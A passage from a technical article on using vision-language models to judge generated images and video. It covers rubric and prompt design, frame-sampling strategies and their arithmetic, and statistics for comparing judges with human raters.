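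GPT-4o therefore tended to favour the same results as people. The check doesn't show how often GPT-4o passed a bad result or failed a good one, which matters more for a resolve rate. Xue and colleagues also didn't separate images from videos, so good agreement on images could hide poor agreement on videos, where people saw the whole clip and GPT-4o saw at most ten frames. Agreement would also have been easier if the handmade results were mostly clear successes. The benchmark uses a single True or False from GPT-4o at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and an average of eight answers may follow human opinion more closely than one answer.

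*ComfySearch* (Su, Lan and colleagues, January 2026) used the same GPT-4o prompt and reported that its system passed 92.5% of the tasks and resolved 71.5%. The researchers also used GPT-4o to choose training data. They ran candidate workflows for each request and kept those whose output the judge accepted, which gave 4,268 pairs of requests and workflows. If GPT-4o regularly misses some kind of requirement, workflows that violate it can enter the training data and then go unpenalized in the final test.

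*Knowledge-Centric Agents for Workflow Generation in ComfyUI* (2026) also reports pass and resolve rates on ComfyBench. By September 2026, *OmniHarness* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had reached a pass rate of 100% and a resolve rate of 92.5%. It resolved 95% of creative tasks, compared with 15% for ComfyAgent two years earlier. Once every workflow runs, only the judge's verdict on the images or video can separate the best systems. A resolve rate of 92.5% leaves 15 of the 200 tasks unresolved, and a judge that wrongly failed one correct output in 20 could account for most of them.

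### What the judge needs for each task

Every judge needs the task and the output. The table shows what else it needs.

| Task | Additional material | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | Exact wording or layout, if the task fixes them | Does the image show everything required? |
| Image editing | Source image, and any mask marking the area to edit | Did the requested change happen? Did everything else stay the same? |
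| Reference-based generation | Every reference image, labelled with its role | Does the output match each reference in the intended respect? |
| Text-to-video | Frames in order, with their times | Do the required events happen, in the right order? |
| Image-to-video | Source image and ordered frames | Does the requested motion happen, and does the video keep the content of the image? |
| Video-to-video | Frames from both videos at matching times | Does the change last throughout, and does the original motion survive? |

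**Text-to-image.** One line of instructions can be enough. *COMFYCLAW* (2026), which tests agents that edit ComfyUI workflows, uses Qwen3-VL-8B as its main judge and VQAScore's single question for two of its test sets. Longer instructions are useful when the task forbids something, but they can leave gaps. OpenAI's guide includes a judge for a mobile checkout screen. An image passes on instruction following if it adds no unrequested components, and fails if an unrequested component "materially alters the UI". The screen in OpenAI's example had harmless "Change" links that the prompt didn't mention, so it met neither condition, and GPT-5.2 passed it. A developer can close the gap by defining only what fails and passing everything else.

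**Image editing.** Like *VIEScore*, OpenAI's guide gives separate grades for making the requested change and for leaving everything else unchanged. In its logo example, the task was to change "FIELD" to "BUTTER" and leave everything else alone. The generator wrote the new word correctly but turned the grey background black and flattened the lettering. GPT-5.2 gave the edit 5 out of 5 for making the change, 0 for leaving the rest unchanged and 2 for keeping the style. Each grade had to reach 4, so the edit failed. The judge needs the original logo as well as the edited one to detect that the background changed.

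ComfyBench shows that image-to-image tasks are too varied for one set of instructions. One task is to replace a red car with a green one and keep everything else the same. Another is to turn a picture of a girl playing the guitar into one of an old man in a forest in the same pose. Only the pose should carry over, so a judge told to check that the rest of the picture is unchanged would reject every correct output. The instructions therefore have to specify what the output should preserve.

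**Reference-based generation.** With several input images, the judge also needs to be told what each one is for. OpenAI's virtual try-on example combines a photograph of a person with a photograph of a jacket. The judge grades the face and body against the first and the clothing against the second. OpenAI's program sends the input images, any mask and the output in a fixed order but without labels, so the judge has to infer which is which. The instructions can identify them with a line such as "image 1 is the person, image 2 is the jacket, image 3 is the result."

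A reference can also show an acceptable answer. *VQ-VA World* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested generators that answer questions with pictures. For example, a generator given a photograph of a broken window and asked what might be on the ground should draw shards of glass. The task doesn't state what the picture should contain, so the judge receives a reference answer along with the question, the original photograph and the output, which it scores 0, 1 or 2. As judges, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 80.6% of the time, close to the 82.5% agreement among the experts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them 73.1% of the time. The instructions should state that the reference is one possible answer, or the judge may mark down a correct picture for looking different.

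Close comparison with a reference can distract a judge from a larger error. In one example from *UniVBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, the judge noted that a cucumber in the video lacked the wrinkles and white dots of the one in the reference image. Human evaluators noticed that the cucumber was cut sideways, which didn't fit the slices on the chopping board. Asking the judge to report the most serious error before small differences might help, though *UniVBench* doesn't test this.

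**Video.** A still frame can show that two animals are present but not that they walked up to the camera and then one of them waved. *UniVBench* uses prompts in a fixed format that makes such events easier to check. Each prompt describes the style and the first frame, then lists the events in order with words such as "first", "then" and "finally", and marks every cut between shots. The benchmark has separate judge instructions for five kinds of video generation. Judging a video generated from text takes about 19,600 tokens, and judging one changed to match a reference image takes about 27,500.

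In image-to-video tasks, the judge needs to see the source image. One ComfyBench task supplies a photograph of a crowd and asks for a two-second video of those people cheering. Without the photograph, a judge would accept any cheering crowd. Another task asks for a video that explores a bedroom shown in a photograph, but the published list of sample tasks labels it as text-to-video. If the program chooses the judge's template by that label, GPT-4o would judge the video without seeing the photograph.

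For video-to-video tasks, the judge needs frames from the same moments in both clips. One ComfyBench task is to redraw a dance video as a black-and-white sketch while keeping the original movements. If the judge were given a frame from one second into the source and another from two seconds into the result, it could wrongly conclude that the movements had changed.

### Requirements that code should check

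Some ComfyBench tasks are hard to judge by looking. In one, the agent must double the frame rate of a video of a passing car by interpolation, creating new frames between the existing ones. GPT-4o can't take video directly, so Xue and colleagues send it up to ten evenly spaced frames. Ten frames from the original clip would look nearly identical to ten from the interpolated one, because both sets would cover the same span of time.

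GPT-4o shrinks a 1024 × 1024 image and a 2048 × 2048 version of it to the same size, which hides the upscaling. Xue and colleagues therefore write the original resolution and frame rate into the prompt.

The judge then has the right numbers, but comparing them is arithmetic, and a few lines of code can do that more reliably. For interpolation by a factor of k, the code can check two conditions:

output frame rate = k × input frame rate

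output frame count ≈ k × input frame count

Both conditions are necessary, because playing the original frames k times as fast would meet the first without adding any frames. The second is approximate because some tools add frames only between existing ones, so doubling 16 frames gives 31.

A workflow that shows every frame twice would satisfy both numerical conditions without making the video smoother. Code can detect exact repeats by comparing neighbouring frames. The judge is more useful for finding faults in the new frames, such as double outlines around a moving car, and it needs consecutive frames at full size to detect them.

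Other tasks specify how the image should be made. One asks the agent to generate a city street at night and then upscale it by a factor of two. The text-to-image template gives GPT-4o only the final resolution, and GPT-4o can't tell from this whether a 1024 × 1024 pixel image started at half that size or was never upscaled. Code can check by looking for an upscaling node in the workflow and reading its factor.

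OpenAI's checkout judge receives no such numbers and, like the flyer judge, it passed a square image for a portrait prompt. The picture may have contained an upright phone screen inside a square frame, which some people would accept. If the file itself had to be portrait, code could have rejected it by comparing its height with its width before the judge was involved. Code can check a video's length and a file's format just as easily.

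### Analysis before the verdict

In ComfyBench, GPT-4o writes its analysis before its verdict. The output format for OpenAI's judge lists the overall verdict first, then the separate grades, then the reason, so a model that writes them in that order can't base its verdict on the grades or the reason. A model that reasons internally before answering can partly avoid this problem, but reordering the fields is a simpler fix.

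Some evidence suggests that written analysis helps. *MINOS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one judge from Qwen3-VL-8B on evaluations that included an analysis, and another on the same data without the analysis. Across 16 datasets, the average Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.409 with analysis and 0.388 without, but only two of the datasets concern generated images. The experiment also compares analysis with no analysis, so it doesn't measure the effect of putting the analysis first.

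The best order for the analysis and the answer also depends on whether the judge makes individual decisions or ranks images. In the DEPICT experiments, having the judge reason before answering improved hard individual decisions but made rankings worse. A judge that returns a pass or fail should therefore write its analysis first, while one that ranks many similar images may do better with a direct answer and that answer's probability.

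### Anchored scales

An anchor is a written description of what a score means. In OpenAI's flyer rubric, a 5 for layout means the flyer is instantly readable, a 3 means it is understandable but has one clear issue, and a score from 0 to 2 means it is confusing. The logo rubric has an anchor for each of the six scores. On whether the edit left the rest of the image unchanged, for example, a 3 means nearby elements changed noticeably but to a limited extent.

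The pass mark has to fit the anchors. A flyer passes with a 3 because a designer can still work with it, but a logo needs a 4 because a company can't use a logo with visible unwanted changes. Anchors also must not overlap. In the logo rubric's scale for making the change, a 2 covers mostly correct edits with a meaningful error and a 1 covers edits with one or more incorrect steps, so a logo with a wrong letter could get either score. It fails either way, but the ambiguity would affect a comparison of average scores.

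Anchors have no effect if the judge doesn't receive them. OpenAI's guide defines six levels of facial similarity for virtual try-on, but the judge's prompt includes only the name of the measure and the range 0 to 5. GPT-5.2 gave the face a 5. OpenAI then ran a second check on a try-on image, letting GPT-5.2 crop and enlarge parts of the pictures. It scored identity at 0.72, apparently out of 1, and reported that the eyes, nose and mouth looked smoother and more idealised than in the original photograph. Under the guide's definitions, even differences visible only on close inspection would lower the score to 4. The second check also used different instructions and closer views, so we can't tell from this example how much the missing anchors mattered.

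Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of written criteria more directly when they trained their judge, *MINOS*. Adding a description of the task and its grading criteria to the same 124,000 training examples raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.363 to 0.371. This gain is small, but a general-purpose model not trained for a particular grading task may depend more on its instructions.

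### An "unclear" answer

Neither ComfyBench nor OpenAI's guide lets the judge answer that it can't tell. ComfyBench makes GPT-4o choose True or False, and OpenAI's guide has judges choose the lower score when they are unsure. Choosing the lower score suits a company that would rather discard a good logo than publish a bad one. It is less suitable for measuring a generator, because an output may fail either because it is wrong or because the judge couldn't see enough.

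Suppose a judge examines 100 videos and finds that 60 meet the requirements, 25 don't, and 15 can't be judged from the sampled frames. The success rate is 60% if the instructions count uncertain cases as failures and 75% if they count them as passes. If the judge can answer "unclear", the developer can report that range and have a person review the 15 videos, or run the judge on them again with more frames.

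The instructions should define each answer narrowly. "No" should mean that the image or frames show that a requirement is unmet, and "unclear" should mean that they don't contain enough evidence to decide. If a task requires a raccoon to wave at the end of a clip, a final frame with both front paws on the ground might justify "no". But if the judge has no frames from the several seconds before that one, "unclear" would be justified, because the raccoon could have waved during the gap.

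The task itself can also be unclear. If four of ComfyBench's eight human raters accept a result and four reject it, the wording probably allows both readings, and neither True nor False is clearly correct. A developer could look for such cases by asking the judge the same question several times and setting aside results that get mixed answers. This method doesn't catch consistent errors, which may occur when the frames given to the judge miss an event.

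Neither Xue and colleagues nor OpenAI tested an "unclear" option, so a developer who adds one should count how often the judge uses it and compare those answers with human verdicts. If the judge answers "unclear" to every difficult question, people will still have to judge most of the difficult cases.

### The generator's name and the output format

A judge can evaluate an image without the name of its generator, and the name could influence the verdict. OpenAI's program sends the judge the prompt, the criteria and the images, and keeps the generator's name in a separate record. The file names also include the generator's name, but the program sends the image data without them. The published ComfyBench prompt doesn't name the agent either.

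Withholding the generator's name can't remove a watermark or a recognisable style. A related risk is that language models may recognise their own outputs and score them higher. *UniVBench* argues that this doesn't apply to its tests, because video generators and vision-language judges have different designs and training data. The argument is plausible but untested, and it is weaker when the same model both generates and judges. In ComfyBench, GPT-4o designs ComfyAgent's workflows and judges the results, although other models make the pictures. Withholding the name takes little effort, but its benefit is unknown because none of these studies compares verdicts with and without it.

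A fixed output format lets a program read the verdict without guessing. ComfyBench asks GPT-4o to put its analysis and its True or False verdict between separate markers. OpenAI uses a schema, which specifies the fields an answer must contain and the type of each. This schema prevents missing fields but still allows some bad answers. It accepts any text as a verdict, including both "PASS" and "pass with minor issues", and any number as a grade, even a 7 on a scale from 0 to 5. A stricter schema would list the permitted verdicts, and the program could reject any grade outside the range.

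Even a correctly formatted answer can contradict itself, for example by failing the flyer's text but passing the flyer as a whole. A developer can prevent this by asking the judge only for the analysis and the separate grades, and letting code apply the pass marks. The code should also record missing outputs separately. OpenAI's program marks a test as failed when the generator returns no image, and Gou and colleagues give such cases a score of 0. Both choices are reasonable for an overall score, but a developer who wants to fix the generator needs to know whether it drew the wrong picture or none. ComfyBench reports two rates for this reason.

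## How a judge sees video

Most video judges receive a selection of still frames, so they can judge only what those frames show and what they can infer from the differences between them. The ComfyBench judge, GPT-4o, gets at most ten frames. A 5-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120, so GPT-4o doesn't see more than 90% of them. If a dancer's arm vanished and came back between two of the ten frames, GPT-4o would have no evidence of it.

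### Choosing the frames

Frame sampling is the choice of which frames to send. There are four main approaches:

- Uniform sampling takes frames at equal intervals across the whole clip.
- Dense sampling takes frames close together, either throughout the clip or within a short part of it.
- Motion-guided sampling first measures how much the picture moves, then takes frames from the moments with the most movement.
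- Requirement-specific sampling chooses frames according to what the judge has to check.

Uniform sampling suits requirements that apply throughout a clip, such as a car staying red. Dense sampling is better for quick movements but uses many more frames. The other two approaches take a limited number of frames from the parts of the clip where they should be most useful. If a raccoon has to wave at the end of a clip, requirement-specific sampling would take most of the frames from the last second or two.

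*KeyFrame-Compass* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) uses requirement-specific sampling to test video generators that work from keyframes, which are pictures that must appear in the video in a given order. Each generator receives 3 to 12 keyframes. Gemini 3.1 Pro divides the finished video into shots and matches the keyframes to them, which gives each keyframe a time window. Software then compares each keyframe with every frame in its window, using an image-similarity model and a pixel comparison, so it can find a keyframe that appears for only one frame.

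Frames chosen to check one requirement can hide a failure on another. The open generator LTX-2.3 came first of six generators at reproducing keyframes, scoring 0.855 out of 1, but second to last on video quality, scoring 0.557. It often jumped from one keyframe to the next like a slideshow, or melted one picture into another. A judge that received only the frames nearest each keyframe would see the right pictures and miss the bad transitions. Tang and colleagues therefore give Gemini frames from the whole clip when it judges video quality.

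### The chance of catching a brief defect

One common form of uniform sampling divides the clip into equal segments and takes the frame at the midpoint of each. With N frames from a clip of T seconds, neighbouring frames are T/N seconds apart. If a defect lasts d seconds and is equally likely to occur at any point, the chance that at least one frame captures it is approximately:

P(captured) = d × N / T, up to a maximum of 1

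If a 5-second clip is divided into ten equal segments and the middle frame of each is sampled, the frames are 0.5 seconds apart. A defect lasting 0.25 seconds then has a 50% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. In a 60-second clip, the ten frames are 6 seconds apart, and the chance falls to about 4%.

| Clip length | Gap between ten frames | Chance of capturing a 0.25-second defect | Evenly spaced frames needed to be sure |
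|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 50% | 20 |
| 10 seconds | 1 second | 25% | 40 |
| 30 seconds | 3 seconds | 8% | 120 |
| 60 seconds | 6 seconds | 4% | 240 |

Frequent defects are easier to catch. If a 60-second clip has five separate quarter-second defects, ten frames have about a 19% chance of capturing at least one. Lasting defects are easier still. If a character's coat changes colour halfway through and stays that way, ten frames will show the change even in a long clip.

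This difference matters for *VAR-Q* (2026), a method for reducing the memory that image and video generators use, because its evaluation uses Claude Opus 4.7 to score long clips. LongLive, one of the generators tested, makes 30-second clips. Twelve midpoint frames from such a clip would be 2.5 seconds apart, so they would have a 10% chance of capturing a quarter-second flicker. But they would be enough to detect severe damage. When the researchers zeroed the 0.5% of stored channels with the largest values, LongLive's output turned into uniform texture or solid blocks, which almost any frame would show.

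A single frame can show a hand with six fingers, but the judge needs several frames to assess order, speed and flicker, because these are differences between frames. To guarantee two frames from an event lasting 0.25 seconds, the video must be sampled at least every 0.125 seconds, or 8 times per second. To judge speed, the model also needs the time of each frame, since a car that moves ten metres between two frames could be crawling or racing, depending on how much time separates them.

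Sampling frames at regular intervals can also hide regular flicker. Suppose a video darkens on every fifth frame and the judge receives every fifth frame. The sampled frames will be either all bright or all dark, so the lighting will look steady.

### Frame count and resolution

Adding frames uses more tokens, and so does making them larger. GPT-5.2 divides pictures into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so a 1280 × 720 frame takes 920 patches and a 640 × 360 frame takes 240. Twelve of the larger frames use as many patches as 46 of the smaller ones. In a 30-second clip, choosing the smaller size would therefore reduce the gap between frames from 2.5 seconds to about 0.65 for the same number of patches.

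The smaller size also removes detail. A face 64 pixels tall would shrink to 32 pixels, the height of a single patch. A judge could probably still detect whether the person was waving, but it might miss a distorted mouth or a wrong name on a badge.

Inbasekar and colleagues send frames at the video's original resolution. They argue that low resolution is one reason VBench, an older video benchmark, misses fine defects. They report that its underlying measures shrink frames to 224 × 224 pixels and that its smoothness scores for six generators all fell between 0.969 and 0.987 out of 1. The explanation is plausible, but VBench also uses different models and has no prompt-specific questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution.

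Long clips make it harder to choose how many frames to sample. At 8 frames per second, the rate Tang and colleagues use, a 45-second clip produces 360 frames. At 920 patches per frame, the video alone comes to more than 330,000 patches. A developer can fix the number of frames, so that longer clips get sparser coverage, or fix the frame rate, so that longer clips need more computation and may exceed the model's context length.

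### Different frames for different questions

*WORLDJEN*, a video benchmark by Inbasekar and colleagues, uses one of three sampling modes, depending on which quality the judge is scoring. In one of them, micro mode, the gaps between sampled frames are based on video at 30 frames per second.

| Mode | Frames | Gap in a 5-second clip | Gap in an 8-second clip | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
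| Holistic | 32 across the clip | 0.16 seconds | 0.25 seconds | Prompt match, composition, lighting and others |
| Sampled | 16 across the clip | 0.31 seconds | 0.5 seconds | Whether subjects, objects and scenes stay consistent |
| Micro | About 12 from the first 2 seconds | 0.17 seconds | 0.17 seconds | Smoothness, flicker, inertia, physics and human bodies |

Micro mode takes every fifth frame from the first 60 and ignores the rest of the video. Inbasekar and colleagues justify this by arguing that physical and motion errors are clearest at the start of an action, "before the generator can accumulate temporal self-consistency". They ran six experiments on the benchmark's design, but none compared the opening with a later part of the video.

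The argument is doubtful, partly because an action doesn't always start when the video does. The instructions for the human annotators describe a basketball player who spins and dunks, and treat clipping through the rim as a serious physical error. If the player reached the rim in the third second, the judge would score physics without seeing the dunk. The researchers also acknowledge that subjects are more likely to change and backgrounds to warp with every extra second. They check for those faults using frames from the whole clip, but nothing suggests that physics becomes more reliable as other aspects of the video get worse.

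Micro mode isn't needed to get closely spaced frames either. In a 5-second clip, holistic mode places frames 0.16 seconds apart, slightly closer than micro mode does. Taking every fifth frame of the whole clip would require 30 frames, two fewer than the benchmark already uses for composition.

Micro mode's fixed window has one advantage over spreading the same number of frames across each clip. Veo 3.1 Fast makes clips of about 8 seconds and the other five generators make clips of about 5 seconds, so spreading the frames samples Veo's clips less densely. A fixed window covers the same length of time for every generator, provided that their frame rates match. Sixty frames last 2 seconds at 30 frames per second but 2.5 seconds at 24. A two-second window starting at a random point would also cover the same length of time for every generator, and it would sometimes include the dunk.

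### Frames around the fastest motion

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation*, choose frames on the assumption that videos go wrong most often where there is a lot of movement. Their method selects ten frames in four steps:

1. It computes optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames, and gives every frame a score based on it.
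2. It smooths the scores and finds the peaks.
3. It keeps the three highest peaks and takes about three neighbouring frames around each.
4. It removes overlaps and fills any remaining places from the gaps.

The judge therefore receives short bursts of consecutive frames, which can show a sudden jump that evenly spaced frames would miss.

To test the method, the researchers collected 80,000 videos from three open generators, with human labels for ten kinds of defect. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM, to answer yes/no questions about each kind. With ten motion-guided frames, it answered 84.4% of test questions correctly. Ten uniform frames gave 80.0%, frames chosen for relevance to the question gave 79.4%, and random frames gave 71.4%. Motion-guided sampling improved on uniform sampling by about 5 percentage points for motion and camera defects and by under 3 for appearance defects.

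Sampling mattered more than model size. A 3-billion-parameter version with motion-guided frames reached 82.7% accuracy, better than the 7-billion-parameter version with uniformly sampled frames. However, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate judge for each sampling method, so the experiment doesn't show how much motion-guided sampling would help a judge without that training. Accuracy also doesn't separate missed defects from false alarms.

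When a video freezes where it should be moving, the method takes no frames from the frozen part because it produces little optical flow. One study found clips from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, that stalled in this way. The method could also spend most of its ten frames on the cuts in a video with several intended cuts, because the whole picture changes at each one. Combining a few evenly spaced frames with the motion-guided ones would reduce both risks.

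### Whether more frames help

Tang and colleagues scored the same videos at 8, 4 and 2 frames per second with the same model and instructions. They report that the scores varied only slightly and that their conclusions didn't change, but they give no figures for the lower rates.

Going from 8 frames per second to 2 reduces the chance of capturing a quarter-second defect from 100% to 50%, by the earlier arithmetic. The scores may have stayed similar because most defects in these videos last longer than half a second, or because Gemini misses brief defects even when they appear in its frames. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares Gemini's scores across frame rates, but doesn't compare the scores at each rate with human verdicts.

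The researchers also ran the judge five times at 8 frames per second. Across those runs, the average scores for video quality, coherence and instruction following had standard deviations of about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each average covers up to 1,380 videos, so random errors on individual videos mostly cancel out. When Inbasekar and colleagues ran their own judge twice, the overall average moved from 4.104 to 4.109 on a five-point scale, but individual scores, each for one quality of one video, moved by 0.44 on average. Repeated runs can therefore give a stable ranking of generators even when the scores for single clips vary.

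In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-Omni, an open model that accepts text, pictures, video and sound, with human judges. They made videos from 300 prompts with Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, and six PhD students rated the clips from 1 to 5 on nine measures. On video quality, the model's Kendall's tau with the human ratings was 0.020 for Sora 2 and −0.041 for Veo 3, so it ordered the clips no better than chance.

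Results did not steadily improve as the frame rate increased. The version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before answering did best on video quality at 3 frames per second, where tau reached 0.126 for Sora 2 and 0.047 for Veo 3, and did worse at higher rates. The version without reasoning generally improved with more frames, but the gains were small and uneven. Liang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Omni can't make full use of extra frames because its developers trained it at low frame rates to save tokens.

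The test was also difficult. Many of the clips were good, with average human quality scores of 4.32 and 4.49 out of 5, so a judge had little difference to detect. Conventional video measures did poorly in the same test too, with correlations between −0.157 and 0.070.

In some tasks, giving a model more frames eventually makes it less accurate. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to name the emotion in videos of real people. Some relevant expressions last only 0.25 to 0.5 seconds, so widely spaced frames often miss them. Accuracy rose as the models received more frames, then fell. The order of the frames made little difference, which suggests the models mostly processed the frames separately and combined the results.

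Developers can run the same check on a video judge by shuffling the frames. If the video is supposed to show a glass filling with water and the judge gives the same verdict on the shuffled frames, the judge probably isn't using frame order.

### Motion that no single frame shows

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan et al., 2025) tested whether VLMs could recognise something visible only through motion. Its 451 videos consist of black and white noise. In most of them, the noise inside a hidden word or shape moves one way and the noise outside it moves the other. A paused frame looks random, but people can read the word as soon as the video plays.

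People identified 98% of the hidden contents, while every model scored 0%. The researchers varied the frame rate from 1 to 30 frames per second for GPT-4o and three open models, and the score stayed at 0%. Training two open models, one of them from the frame-rate test, on 400 of the videos didn't help either. The newest models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, date from 2025, so these results may not apply to judges built on late-2026 models.

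Sparse frames would have been a problem even for a model that could perceive motion, since human accuracy fell from about 95% at 20 frames per second to 59% at 10, 13% at 5 and zero at 1. Most of the judges described here receive 10 frames per second or fewer, so they may lack the necessary frames as well as the ability to use them.

Ordinary generated videos are much easier for a model to interpret than moving noise. If a person walks across a room, each frame shows where the person is, and a model can work out the direction from two frames. The result matters more for defects that people notice mainly through movement, such as a slight tremble or a skin texture that slides across a face. Describing the main action correctly is weak evidence that a judge can detect these defects.

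Making motion visible in still frames can help. Upadhyay and colleagues used optical flow to find the edges of moving areas and drew those edges onto the frames, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0% to 59%. Accuracy was 83% on still shapes but only 4% on moving scenes, where the edges were too broken to interpret.

Text descriptions can serve the same purpose. Tang and colleagues used another model to estimate how the camera moved and gave Gemini a description such as "tilt up", so that it wouldn't mistake camera movement for a subject drifting out of place. Agarwal and colleagues had a VLM summarise the frames between the selected ones and supplied the summaries with the selected frames, which improved emotion recognition. With either method, a mistake in the description can make the verdict wrong.

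### Why the findings differ

A judge can report a defect only if the frames capture it and the model notices it:

P(reported) = P(captured) × P(noticed, if captured)

Suppose a sample of ten frames captures a brief defect half the time, and the model detects 20% of the defects captured. It will report the defect in 10% of videos. Twenty frames could capture the defect every time, which would raise the reporting rate to 20% if the detection rate stayed the same. But if the extra frames interfere with detection and halve its rate, the model will still report the defect in 10% of videos. Adding more than twenty frames can't improve capture but may reduce detection further. This would produce the rise and fall that Agarwal and colleagues observed.

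Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that noticing defects is often the weaker step. Given ten evenly spaced frames per video, GPT-5 answered 67.2% of the questions about defects correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 55.6%, compared with 80.0% for their trained 7-billion-parameter model. The frames must often have contained usable evidence that the larger models missed. Some of the difference may arise because the trained model learned how the annotators applied the categories or how common each defect was.

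Different models can also give very different scores to the same frames. Inbasekar and colleagues scored 120 videos with both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using identical questions. For freedom from flicker, Gemini's average was about 4.5 out of 5 and Claude's was about 3.2, and better sampling wouldn't show which was right.

This two-step account also fits the other results. Better sampling helped the trained judge because it could recognise more of the defects it received. Qwen3-Omni was poor at recognising small visual faults, so extra frames helped it little. The chance of noticing the hidden words in moving noise was zero, so no frame rate could help.

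The findings on video quality also depend on what each study asked the judge to rank. Liang and colleagues compared clips from the same generator, many of them good. Tang and colleagues compared clips from five generators of widely varying ability. Where the experts had a clear preference, the automatic score favored the same video as most of them in 81% of cases. The judge Tang and colleagues used was also a stronger model and received scores from a dedicated video-quality model. A judge that is useful for comparing a good generator with a poor one may still be unable to pick the best of several good clips.

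### Video files and sound

A model that accepts a video file directly may still process only some of its frames. Qwen3-Omni works from sampled frames, and the frame rate affects its answers. An interface that took one frame per second by default would get five frames from a 5-second clip, half as many as ComfyBench sends. If the provider changed that default, the developer's judge could score the same clip differently, even though the model name stayed the same.

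Extracting the frames beforehand avoids this uncertainty. Inbasekar and colleagues used the same extraction code for Gemini and Claude, so both models received frames from the same moments. Developers who prefer to send a video file should record the frame rate and resolution that the interface uses. If the documentation doesn't give these, they can print the time in large digits on every frame of a test video and ask the model to list the times it sees. The list may contain reading errors, but it should show roughly how far apart the sampled frames are.

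A file may also include sound, which still frames leave out. Some of the videos in *WORLDJEN* have soundtracks, but its judge doesn't score the sound. Liang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni was better at judging what a sound was than when it occurred. On whether the sound matched the prompt, its tau with human ratings was 0.292 for Sora 2 and 0.224 for Veo 3, higher than for CLAP, a model that compares audio with text. On synchronization, its tau was 0.142 for Sora 2 and 0.045 for Veo 3, lower than the 0.178 and 0.224 of the specialised model Synchformer.

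Qwen3-Omni also scored timing too high. Its synchronization scores averaged 4.37 and 4.27 out of 5, compared with 3.41 and 3.60 from human raters, who noticed speech when lips weren't moving and typing sounds when hands were still. A single frame of someone at a keyboard is enough to make a typing sound seem appropriate, but checking the timing requires closely spaced frames. At 2 frames per second, two hands can meet and the clap can sound a quarter of a second later, both between the same two frames.

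Specialised measures don't fully solve the problem. Tang and colleagues use two audio-visual similarity measures to score how well sound and picture fit together. Where human experts had a clear preference, these measures agreed with it 73% of the time, compared with 84% for the instruction-following scores. For a requirement such as lip-sync, a developer should use a dedicated synchronisation model and have people check a sample of the videos with the sound on.

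## What agreement with human raters shows

Developers usually justify a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones on a sample of outputs. If the two agree closely, the judge takes over from people on everything that follows. Xue and colleagues made this case for the ComfyBench judge with a rank correlation of 0.737 on 70 results. The argument depends on five premises:

- The human labels are sound.
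- The checked sample resembles the outputs that the judge will grade later.
- The statistic fits the decision that the developer has to make.
- The judge's errors fall evenly across the generators being compared.
- Neither the judge nor the generators change after the check.

If any of these is false, a judge can agree well with people in a study and still mislead the developer who relies on it.

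### What the statistics measure

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and people give the same verdict. It depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If people pass 95% of the images in a sample, a judge that passes every image agrees with them 95% of the time, even though it detects no faults.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

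κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the human would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score a judge gets if it passes everything.

Percent agreement and kappa can give very different pictures of the same judge. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), an automatic judge and human reviewers decided whether generated images showed particular value orientations. The judge agreed with the majority of reviewers on 77.5% of 240 items, close to the 78.6% average agreement between pairs of reviewers. But it detected only 19 of the 73 items in which most reviewers found the orientation, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the majority on 69.6% of items. The kappa between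 the judge and the majority, calculated from these counts, is about 0.33. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.51 on a version of kappa for several raters.

AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random correct output above a random incorrect one. It is calculated without a pass mark, so a judge that gave every correct image 0.99 and every incorrect one 0.98 would have a perfect AUROC, even though it would accept them all at a pass mark of 0.5.

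Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau counts pairs of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Spearman's rho uses the difference d between each item's positions in the two orderings. With n items and no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Neither measure detects a judge that is too lenient, because adding two points to every score leaves the order unchanged.

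The right statistic therefore depends on what the developer will do with the verdicts.

| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject each output | False passes and false fails at the chosen pass mark |
| Keep the best of several images for one prompt | How often the judge and people prefer the same image |
| Report a generator's success rate | False passes and false fails on that generator's outputs |
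| Decide which generator is better | Agreement on the order of generators, and error rates for each |

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing between pass-or-fail judges by averaging the share of good outputs each judge passes and the share of bad outputs it fails. A judge that passes everything scores 50%, however many of the outputs are good.

### How the question changes the human labels

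Human labels depend on what the researchers ask. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected more than 100,000 annotations on images that four generators made from about 2,000 prompts. Depending on which of four templates they used, raters gave an overall score for how well an image matched its prompt, marked the match word by word, answered DSG's small questions, or compared two images side by side. The table shows the average ratings from the first three templates, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 1,000 prompts drawn from existing collections.

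| Template | Imagen | Muse | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Word by word | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| DSG questions | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

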